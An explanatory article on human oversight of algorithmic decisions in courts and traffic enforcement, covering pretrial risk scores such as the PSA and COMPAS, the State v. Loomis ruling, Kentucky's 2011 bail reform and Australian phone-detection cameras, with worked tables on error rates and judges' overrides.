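# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions in courts and traffic enforcement

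## Where algorithms and people meet in courts and traffic enforcement

Courts and traffic authorities both use software to help decide what happens to people accused of breaking the law. In American courts, risk assessment tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again, and judges consult those estimates when they set bail or pass sentence. In Australia and elsewhere, traffic cameras photograph vehicles, and image-recognition software picks out drivers who seem to be holding a phone or not wearing a seat belt. An employee usually confirms the offence before a fine goes out. The law in both settings generally reserves the decision for a person, and some recent statutes spell out what that person must be able to do. Human oversight here means that a person judges an algorithm's output before it affects anyone and can reject it.

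Pretrial risk tools and phone-detection cameras are both past the experimental stage. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a national scan in which about two thirds of the American counties surveyed reported using a risk tool before trial. New South Wales has run phone-detection cameras since December 2019.

### From arrest to sentence

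Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a less serious offence), another charge is still pending, and he missed one court date last year. After booking, staff look up his record and score him on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known American tool that uses nine facts about age, charge and criminal history and requires no interview. It produces separate results for failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the full point tables, so anyone can work out the results by hand.

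| Fact about the man | Points: failure to appear | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not counted | 2 | not counted |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not counted |
| **Total** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result after conversion** | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **5 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **no violence flag** |

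If he were 23 with the same record, his new-arrest total would fall to 5 and his score to 4.

These results are risk scores. They become a recommendation, such as release without cash bail, only when someone attaches consequences to them. Each jurisdiction sets these consequences in a table that Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix. For a defendant with scores of 4 and 5, one county might require a monthly phone call and its neighbour might require weekly reporting. The matrix is local policy, and the national data behind the scores do not determine it. The *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores, applies the local matrix and prepares the assessment report, so software can handle the whole step from scores to recommendation.

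The report then goes to a judge, who decides whether the man goes home and on what conditions. Judges have a few minutes per case for this, according to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. The PSA covers almost none of the other considerations that belong in the decision when detention is at stake. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, a primer for judges and lawyers, Desmarais and Lowder (2019) list these as the circumstances of the offence, the weight of the evidence, any factors that state law prescribes, and the arguments of prosecution and defence.

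The judge may find the recommendation too strict or too lax and set it aside. A decision by the responsible person that departs from the recommendation is an override. Some tools also let the official who fills in the assessment raise or lower the result before the judge sees it. Desmarais and Lowder treat that adjustment as part of the tool, separate from the judge's discretion. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* proposes that judges write a detailed explanation each time they depart from a recommendation. That would discourage arbitrary departures, but it would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, which matters when a judge has only minutes to decide.

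If the man pleads guilty, a second assessment may follow. Before sentencing, the court can order a background report, which in some states includes a score from a tool such as COMPAS, a commercial product whose exact formula is not public. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered its use in *State v. Loomis*. This forecast covers a longer period than the one in the first assessment. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, the makers of COMPAS define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, and they first developed the software to help corrections departments manage caseloads. In principle, the score also counts for less than in the first assessment, because a sentence has to reflect punishment and deterrence as well as risk. A judge can accept that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend and still send him to prison for what he did.

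### How accurate the scores are

*Man and Machine*, a review of the research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), finds that most risk tools in use are old-fashioned actuarial scales, like the one in the table above. Developers take past cases, measure how strongly each recorded fact is associated with later arrests or missed hearings, and assign points accordingly. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it too is close to a simple weighted sum. The only working exception that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify is a machine-learning system at Pennsylvania's parole board.

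Researchers usually grade these tools by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released defendant who was later arrested than to one who was not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, the 2021 review found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Desmarais and colleagues describe the predictive validity in their 11 studies as typically good to excellent, but "excellent" is too generous, since even a tool with an AUC of 0.73 ranks roughly 27 in every 100 pairs in the wrong order. They found that predictive validity was generally similar across racial groups, though it was notably lower for defendants of colour in three comparisons.

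A tool with a higher AUC ranks people better, but it may classify fewer of them correctly. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two imaginary tools that sort the same ten people. The tool with an AUC of 0.84 classifies 60 per cent of them correctly at the usual cut-off, while the tool with an AUC of 0.64 classifies 80 per cent correctly. What happens to defendants depends on where someone draws the line between "high risk" and the rest, and the AUC doesn't show where that line is.

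Any cutoff produces two kinds of error. A false positive flags someone who would not or did not offend, and a false negative misses someone who would or did. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 defendants and a tool with an AUC of about 0.7.

| | Would be arrested again if released | Would not be arrested again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags as high risk | 120 | 180 (false positives) | 300 |
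| Tool does not flag | 80 (false negatives) | 620 | 700 |
| **Total** | **200** | **800** | **1,000** |

The tool is right about 740 people, but 180 of the 300 it flags would not have reoffended. A tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 800, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when most people do not reoffend. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives. If the tool flagged only the 100 highest scorers, false positives might drop to 45 while false negatives rose to 145. A county's choice between these errors depends on how it weighs needless detention against preventable crime, which cannot be determined statistically. Desmarais and Lowder therefore call the labels "low", "moderate" and "high" a policy decision.

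Risk labels can mislead judges. The federal courts' pretrial tool sorts defendants into five levels, and The Appeal reports that fewer than 20 per cent of those in the highest level are charged with a new offence while on release. A judge could easily assume that level five means near-certain trouble.

No court can fill in the whole table for its own defendants, because nobody observes what the people it detained would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The tools count arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do.

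### From photograph to fine

Cameras over Australian motorways use an infra-red flash to photograph the inside of passing cars by day or night, and software examines each photograph within moments. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) classes the state's phone and seat-belt system as machine learning and computer vision. The system learned from data to recognise a phone in a hand and, unlike the PSA, has no table of points that a driver could add up.

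Most photographs taken by phone detection cameras never reach a human reviewer. When New South Wales switched its system on, Information Age's *Phone detection cameras switched on in NSW* quoted the transport authority's promise to delete images that did not trigger the software, typically within an hour. The authority would pixelate and crop the remaining images and pass them to a person for adjudication. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reported that Queensland's software cut the number of cases needing human review by 98 per cent.

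The reviewer, the officer or employee who checks the image before a fine is issued, can look at the same evidence as the software to see whether the object is a phone. A judge cannot check a risk score this way because it predicts future behavior. But the image may not settle the question, since a dark rectangle in a hand may be a phone or a wallet, and cropping the photograph to protect the privacy of the people in the car also removes context.

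If the reviewer confirms the offence, the authority sends a notice. In South Australia, an adjudicator reviews all images from detected incidents before any notice is sent, according to Think Road Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The driver can pay, ask for a review, name someone else as the driver, or choose to be prosecuted in court. Contesting the fine may be difficult. Before the New South Wales launch, Ian Faulks, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, warned that the legislation would presume the object in the image to be a phone and leave the driver to prove that it was a chocolate bar.

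### Four ways to divide the work

Statutes and press releases tend to describe all of these arrangements with the phrase "a human makes the final decision", though how much the human has to do varies widely.

| Arrangement | What reaches the person | Example | Errors the person can stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine informs | A score, among other material | Risk score in a sentencing report | Both kinds |
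| The machine recommends | A proposed action | Release Conditions Matrix at a bail hearing | Both kinds |
| The machine filters | Only the cases that the software selected | Phone and seat-belt cameras | False positives only |
| The machine decides, subject to appeal | Nothing, unless someone objects | Fines without a reviewer | None |

An algorithm that informs a judge leaves more for the judge to decide than one that recommends an action. A judge who sees a score of "5 out of 6" still has to work out what to do, whereas a judge who sees "release with weekly reporting" can simply sign. Many bail courts show both the score and the recommendation on the same page.

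Software that filters cases changes the human's job more than software that scores them. A bail judge meets every defendant, including those with low scores, and can be stricter or more lenient than the score suggests. A camera reviewer never sees the drivers the software missed, and their photographs may be deleted within the hour. This is easy to defend in traffic enforcement, where a missed phone user only escapes a fine, but it means the reviewer can correct false accusations and not missed offences.

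When a machine issues fines and a person reviews them only on appeal, there is no human oversight in the strict sense, because the review comes after the fine. New South Wales may adopt this system. The motoring site WhichCar reports that the state's transport agency has proposed ending human checks of phone and seat-belt images, though the plan had yet to go before the government. Data published the year before showed that reviewers rejected more than 15 per cent of the seat-belt cases the software flagged. Without reviewers, drivers would have to find those errors themselves.

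### Telling real oversight from nominal oversight

Oversight can fail even when a person has the right role and powers. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite available information that should have led to a different decision. For example, a reviewer studies the photograph, sees something that could be a wallet, and still accepts the software's result. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without examining them. Better training might help with automation bias, but it will do little for a reviewer who rubber-stamps because a quota allows only two seconds per image.

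Whether oversight works in a given court or camera scheme comes down to three questions:

- Did the person have the information, time and authority to disagree?
- Did disagreement improve the decision?
- Who answered for the errors?

The last of these is about accountability, which requires an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, be open to challenge on it and bear consequences if it is wrong. Under Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Principles, which the Queensland Audit Office reproduces, identifiable people should similarly be responsible for outcomes, and those affected should have a way to challenge them. In practice, a wrongly detained defendant could blame the judge, the county that wrote the matrix, the developer of the scale or the clerk who mistyped a conviction, and each of them could blame another.

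Officials and researchers often use the override rate instead because it is easy to count, but it answers none of the three questions. A judge who follows the tool in 95 per cent of cases may have read every file and agreed, or may have had no time to read any. Frequent overrides are no better as evidence of quality, since a judge can reject sound recommendations as readily as bad ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the many overrides in American studies as a sign that judges do not rely too heavily on the tools. This is a fair argument against wholesale rubber-stamping, but it does not show whether the judges overrode the right cases. The rate also does not identify who must explain or correct a mistake.

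An overall override rate can hide which way the overrides went. In Santa Cruz County, California, Human Rights Watch found that judges agreed with 84 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 47 per cent of the recommendations to release, figures that The Appeal cites. An average of the two would suggest that judges exercised a fair amount of independence, but it would not show that they rejected recommendations to release at a much higher rate than recommendations to detain.

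## State v. Loomis: sentencing with a secret risk score

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score before sentencing someone, even though neither the judge nor the defendant can find out how the software calculated it. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote the court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, and no justice dissented. Her main condition was that the score must not determine the sentence, but it is hard to know when it has.

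### The sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting and alleged that he had been the driver. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He made a plea deal on two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in", so the judge could still consider them when sentencing him on the remaining two. Loomis faced at most seventeen and a half years.

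The trial judge, Scott Horne, ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. It rated Loomis high risk on all three. The Department of Corrections had added an instruction not to use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless told Horne that the scores were factors in determining the right sentence.

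Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools. He imposed consecutive terms totaling six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that Northpointe had not designed its COMPAS software for decisions about imprisonment. He added that a judge reading the bars did not know whether the software was comparing the defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused, saying that he had used the scores to corroborate his findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them. Much of the Supreme Court's reasoning depends on that statement.

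### Three objections and the court's answers

Loomis based his appeal on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence never saw. Bradley thought the comparison imperfect, because Loomis had seen everything that Horne had seen. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He was also free to argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

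The evidence on how well COMPAS predicts reoffending was mixed. A New York study had found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 California study reported no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found the general scale acceptable but not the violence scale. Nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Bradley wrote that the court was in no position to judge the science.

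Loomis also argued that the use of COMPAS meant he was sentenced as a member of a group. Thompson compared the software to car insurance, where a company prices a driver by the accident record of similar drivers. According to the Department of Corrections, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The court accepted that a sentence determined by such a score would raise a due process problem. But it held that the score, used alongside other evidence, gave a judge more information for tailoring the sentence. Judges could disagree with the score, as the department expected its own staff to do in about 10 per cent of cases.

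Loomis's last objection was to the use of gender. He believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the State maintained that the software only compared men with men and women with women. Neither side could prove its version because the method was secret. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his gender. It therefore approved the use of gender without knowing how COMPAS used it. The court did not decide whether using gender violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim.

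### Limits and written cautions

The court barred judges from using a risk score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence. They may use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether supervision would be safe, and to set conditions such as drug testing or electronic monitoring.

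These rules are hard to reconcile. A judge who gives low scorers probation and high scorers prison is using the score to decide who goes to prison. Horne had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, yet Bradley concluded that he had given them "little or no weight". Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She supported the distinction with dictionary definitions, but it is hard to tell from a court transcript which of the two a judge has done.

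Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must also list these limits and give the judge five written cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
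- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and users must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the list of cautions as new research appeared. None of the five cautions contains a number, so a judge can't learn from them how often a "high" label is wrong.

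### Whether the score decided the case

An appeal court has the transcript and the judge's stated reasons. In Loomis's case it also had Horne's assurance, given after Loomis had challenged the sentence, about what he would have done without the risk score. Horne could have been sincere and still mistaken. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites research in which people deferred to automated advice, or changed how they made decisions because of it, without noticing. A judge would give the same assurance whether or not this had happened to him.

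Asking a judge for reasons independent of the score helps less than one might expect. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history. Horne cited Loomis's history and his record under supervision as separate grounds for prison, but the COMPAS report also included the arrests, the returns to custody and the new charges while on probation. When he said the scores supported his evaluation, he was to some extent counting the same facts twice.

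The burden of proof also favours the original sentence, because a defendant in Wisconsin must show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. Most people with a high score have a record that could justify prison anyway, and a judge who has read the cautions is unlikely to say that the score was decisive. The limit will probably overturn a sentence only if the judge gives the score as the sole reason for it.

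Loomis's case was a weak one for testing the rule. His lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS, and the read-in charges were serious. Horne may well have been right that he would have given the same sentence without the score. A provisional sentence, written down before the judge opens the COMPAS report, would be better evidence, because an appeal court could compare it with the final one. The ruling doesn't require this. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would give an appeal court more information, but it would still have to rely on the judge's own account.

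### Contesting a trade secret

Loomis could verify his answers, but he could not examine how much each one counted towards his COMPAS score. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises the court for never addressing this. Because he did not know the weights, he could not argue that COMPAS gave some fact too much weight. If he had shown that he had eleven earlier arrests and not twelve, he could have had the answer corrected, but he could not have worked out whether the correction changed his score. A defendant assessed with the PSA could have, because its point tables are public.

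Northpointe has published part of the method. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the company's guide presents the violence score as a weighted sum of five variables, including age, but gives the weights as symbols rather than numbers. A defendant can learn that his age affected the result, but not whether it moved him by one point on the scale or by five.

Northpointe asked to file a brief on the history and accuracy of COMPAS, and the court refused without comment. Abrahamson thought this was a mistake, because the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers at the hearing how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. In its guide, Northpointe also encourages staff to use their professional judgement and override the computed risk where appropriate, which is consistent with what the court later asked of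 judges. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company, now trading as equivant, told customers that Wisconsin could continue to use COMPAS and quoted the condition that judges observe the limitations.

Bradley defended the use of scores by arguing that, without them, judges and corrections officers often decide on treatment and supervision by intuition or standard practice. This is a good reason to let judges see imperfect statistics, but not a reason to keep them secret. Abrahamson cited research in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS. If that is right, Wisconsin could have gotten much the same information from a formula that any defendant could check.

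### Testing the cautions

The court assumed that judges who read the cautions would weigh the scores more appropriately. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested that assumption in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience but no legal training and asked them whether to grant bail in fifty real cases. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. In the standard version, participants decided once before seeing the machine's prediction and again afterward, and some also saw the warnings that the Wisconsin court had prescribed.

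As Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises the results, the warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and how confident they felt, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at picking out the defendants who went on to reoffend. The researchers then tried several variations:

| What the researchers changed | Effect on decisions |
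|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially none |
| Plain language and a statement that the predictions had low accuracy | Essentially none |
| Prediction shown from the start, with no earlier decision | None |
| More cases with violent crime | None |
| Feedback and a reward for correct answers | Small and statistically weak |
| Feedback, reward and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less often, particularly when it was closer to the truth |

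The last result is the most worrying, because it suggests that a warning strong enough to change behaviour may make people distrust accurate predictions. A general warning does not help the reader tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one.

The participants were not judges, and they were deciding on bail rather than a sentence, with nobody's liberty at stake. A judge may be more used to discounting doubtful evidence, but a Wisconsin judge sees the same five cautions on every report and may soon stop reading them. Warnings can work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that they made people less likely to acquire an AI system's bias. For the Wisconsin cautions, though, the best direct evidence is that they change people's opinions of a defendant but not their decisions about him.

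### Errors by race and in each direction

The caution about minority offenders refers to a dispute that began two months before the ruling. Journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later offending in Broward County, Florida. They found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, because if one group has a higher rate of recorded reoffending, more of its members will receive high scores, including more people who would not have reoffended. *Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) reports that several legal scholars concluded that one tool may be unable to satisfy competing standards of fairness.

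Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024), in *Code is law*, reanalysed the same Florida data and made a different complaint, that COMPAS is biased against defendants of every race. They considered what would happen if a judge jailed everyone at or above a certain score. Their test group held 1,440 people, of whom 514 reoffended within two years. The table shows their counts for two cut-offs. The other two rows are calculated by subtraction from their figures.

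| Rule for jailing | Jailed but did not reoffend | Released and reoffended | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 4 or more | 577 | 73 | 650 |
| Score of 7 or more | 239 | 275 | 514 |
| Nobody | 0 | 514 | 514 |
| Corrected model, on average | 165 | 313 | 478 |

A judge who used a cut-off of 7 would make as many mistakes as one who released everybody, because keeping 239 future reoffenders in jail would also mean jailing 239 people unnecessarily. With a cut-off of 4, the trade-off is worse for defendants. Engel and colleagues also built a corrected model, a neural network trained to make as few errors as possible. It jails far fewer people unnecessarily than a cut-off of 4 does, but it releases 313 people who reoffend instead of 73. They do not claim that this is the right balance. They argue that the balance is currently built into a company's software, and that legislators or courts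 should choose it openly instead.

The COMPAS manual leaves the choice of cut-off to the user, so "biased against defendants" is too strong a description of these figures. The researchers also call a score of 4 "medium risk", although by their own account the manual puts it in the low band. Their starkest number therefore applies to a judge who is stricter than the vendor's labels. Their stronger objection is that nobody tells the judge how many unnecessary detentions a given cut-off would produce. The Wisconsin cautions also omit this information, which would be more useful on a report than most of what is there.

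### Beyond Wisconsin

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place but binding only in Wisconsin. Indiana's courts had already considered similar tools. In *Rhodes v. State*, the state's Court of Appeals worried that a standardised scoring model undercut the judge's duty to craft an individual sentence, but the Indiana Supreme Court took a more favourable view in *Malenchik v. State* in 2010. It encouraged judges to use risk assessments when deciding how an offender should serve a sentence, but said they should not be used as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or to set the sentence's total length. Bradley drew on that decision when setting the limits in *Loomis*, which remains a starting point for legal work on risk scores. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), which proposes ways for judges to examine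 such tools for fairness, still treats *Loomis* as the case closest to its proposals.

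## Kentucky and Virginia: judges told to consult a score

An appeal court that reviews a single sentence, as Wisconsin's did in *Loomis*, can seldom tell whether a risk score changed it. Researchers have a better chance when a state changes its rules on a known date, because they can compare thousands of decisions made before and after the change. Economists call this a natural experiment. Kentucky made such a change in 2011, when a new law required judges to consider a pretrial risk score and recommended release for most defendants. Virginia had introduced a risk score at the sentencing of nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s. Neither state assigned scores to cases at random, as trials in Wisconsin and Utah did, so the reliability of the results depends on how well researchers could rule out other causes.

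### Kentucky's default of release

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. From March 2011 its courts used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist the state's pretrial agency built from its own records. Most of the yes-or-no questions concerned criminal history, such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear. Others covered the current charge, whether the defendant had a verified local address, and whether he had any means of support. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

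*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how judges made bail decisions by telephone. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, calculated the risk score and called a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The officer described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but did not have to. Officers gave only the level, so a judge who heard "moderate" did not know whether the score was 6 points or 13.

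House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade in which the number of people behind bars in Kentucky had grown sharply. It made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call and recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who still wanted money bail had to give a reason, but a couple of words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

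This was a sharp break with practice. About 90 per cent of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, yet judges had been releasing just under a third of defendants without asking for money. Where to set the cut-off was a policy choice. The legislature's recommendation covered scores below 14, while Albright calculates that one matching judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4.

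### How far judges moved

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, was the first to study the law's effects, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, and rose more among those at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site. Kentucky also replaced its checklist with the PSA in 2013, so the change of tool could explain some of the decline.

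A fall in money bail also overstates how many more people went home, because some defendants would have paid and left jail anyway. In a policy brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the tools had little effect on incarceration. Judges also varied widely in how they used them, although the hope behind such tools, according to the brief, was that decisions would be more standardised and jail reserved for the riskiest offenders.

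Albright's paper covers about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. It compares low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Albright left out the many minor offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would have altered the mix of people in jail. The table shows how often judges released people without money bail. The last column adds the estimated rise to the starting rate, which is a fair approximation because the rate for high-risk defendants barely changed.

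| Defendants | Before the law | Estimated rise | Approximate rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points | 46% |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 15 points | 75% |
| Score of 13, the top of the moderate level | 18% | 10 points | 28% |

The law therefore increased lenient decisions by about half, but judges still overrode its recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered. At the top of the moderate level, they overrode it about seven times in ten. Someone who considered only the rise or only the override rate would conclude either that the law succeeded or that judges ignored it.

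Judges departed from the recommendation much more often as the score increased, even though the law set the same recommendation for a score of 13 as for a score of 0. They had no access to the score, but they could hear about missed court dates and earlier convictions on the phone. This suggests that many judges kept their own threshold for release and moved it partway towards the legislature's.

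### Separating the advice from the score

The 2011 law gave judges recommendations and ensured that they heard the risk level. Most studies of risk tools cannot separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it, because courts usually introduce both together. Kentucky had the prediction before it added the recommendation. Albright used this to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone, by comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off between 13 and 14 points. Their predicted risk is almost the same, but only those with 13 points or fewer get a recommendation of release.

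The calculation has four steps:

1. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The recommendation could explain this gap, but so could the word "high" in place of "moderate". Defendants just above the cut-off were also more likely to have a felony conviction.
2. Before the law, the labels and the difference in convictions already existed, but there was no recommendation. The gap then was 6.5 points.
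3. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves about 6.2 points for the recommendation.
4. Some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law. To estimate how many, Albright turned to the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges used the risk level in about 80 per cent of the earlier cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

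About five or six more defendants in every hundred near the cut-off avoided money bail. Albright describes this as an increase of 30 to 40 per cent, because only 16 per cent of defendants just above the cut-off avoided it. The change is consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, which concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The estimate relies on less than three months of data from before the law, which makes the earlier gap noisy.

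A second test is more persuasive because it does not depend on guessing how many judges had taken the risk level into account before. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors: no missed court dates, no pending cases and no convictions. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk. If the recommendation mattered only as information, the law should not have changed decisions in these cases. Instead, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

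Earlier research on sentencing found something similar. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on cases in which officials had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low affected the sentences judges imposed, which is a warning about relying on the final decision-maker to catch errors.

### Blame for a lenient mistake

Albright argues that a recommendation containing no new information can still lead a judge to release someone, because it shifts some of the blame for a mistake to the legislature. If the released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the law recommended release.

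In Albright's model, the judge compares the expected criticism from each decision. If the judge demands money, the expected criticism is the chance that the defendant stays in jail, multiplied by the criticism for detaining people. If the judge releases the defendant without money, it is the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again, multiplied by the criticism for releasing him. The judge demands money whenever release has the higher expected criticism.

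As an invented example, suppose half of the defendants who face money bail stay in jail, and the judge receives 2 units of criticism for each detention. Demanding money then brings 1 unit of criticism on average. If releasing a defendant who then commits misconduct brings 10 units, the judge will release only defendants whose risk of misconduct is below 10 per cent. If the recommendation halves that criticism to 5 units, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent risk is now released, although the judge's estimate of his risk has not changed.

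The pattern in Kentucky fits this account. Lenient decisions became more common at every score from 0 to 13 and stayed at about the same rate at 14 and above, where judges had no recommendation to cite. But other explanations also fit. The recommendation came from a statute, so judges might have followed it out of respect for the legislature, without thinking about blame. Demanding money also became slightly more work, because judges now had to give a reason. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with a change in incentives.

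The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. After New York changed its bail laws, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case supports the idea that officials put themselves at risk when they depart from an assessment. But it conflicts with the model's assumption that nobody blames a judge who set money bail, because the defendant did have to pay bail and the public blamed officials for setting it too low.

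Elections provide a better test, because that is when criticism is most likely to cost judges their jobs. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny is a more plausible cause than a change in how accurate the judges thought the tool was, since their opinion of it is unlikely to have improved for only a few weeks.

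If Albright is right, the designers of a recommendation can use it to push judges toward release or detention, because a judge who releases a defendant is less exposed to blame when the recommendation was to release than when it was to detain. This protection also weakens accountability, because a judge who follows the recommendation can blame the legislature, and the legislature can reply that the judge was free to disagree.

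### Race and the moderate-risk label

Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants when the defendant was black than when the defendant was white. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* quotes Stevenson's interpretation that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for black ones.

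A moderate label covers eight scores, so black defendants at that level might have had higher scores on average. This probably does not explain much, because judges in the 2025 paper were about equally lenient across the whole range from 6 to 13. Judges also heard details that the checklist did not record, such as the circumstances of the alleged offence, and these could have differed between the two groups.

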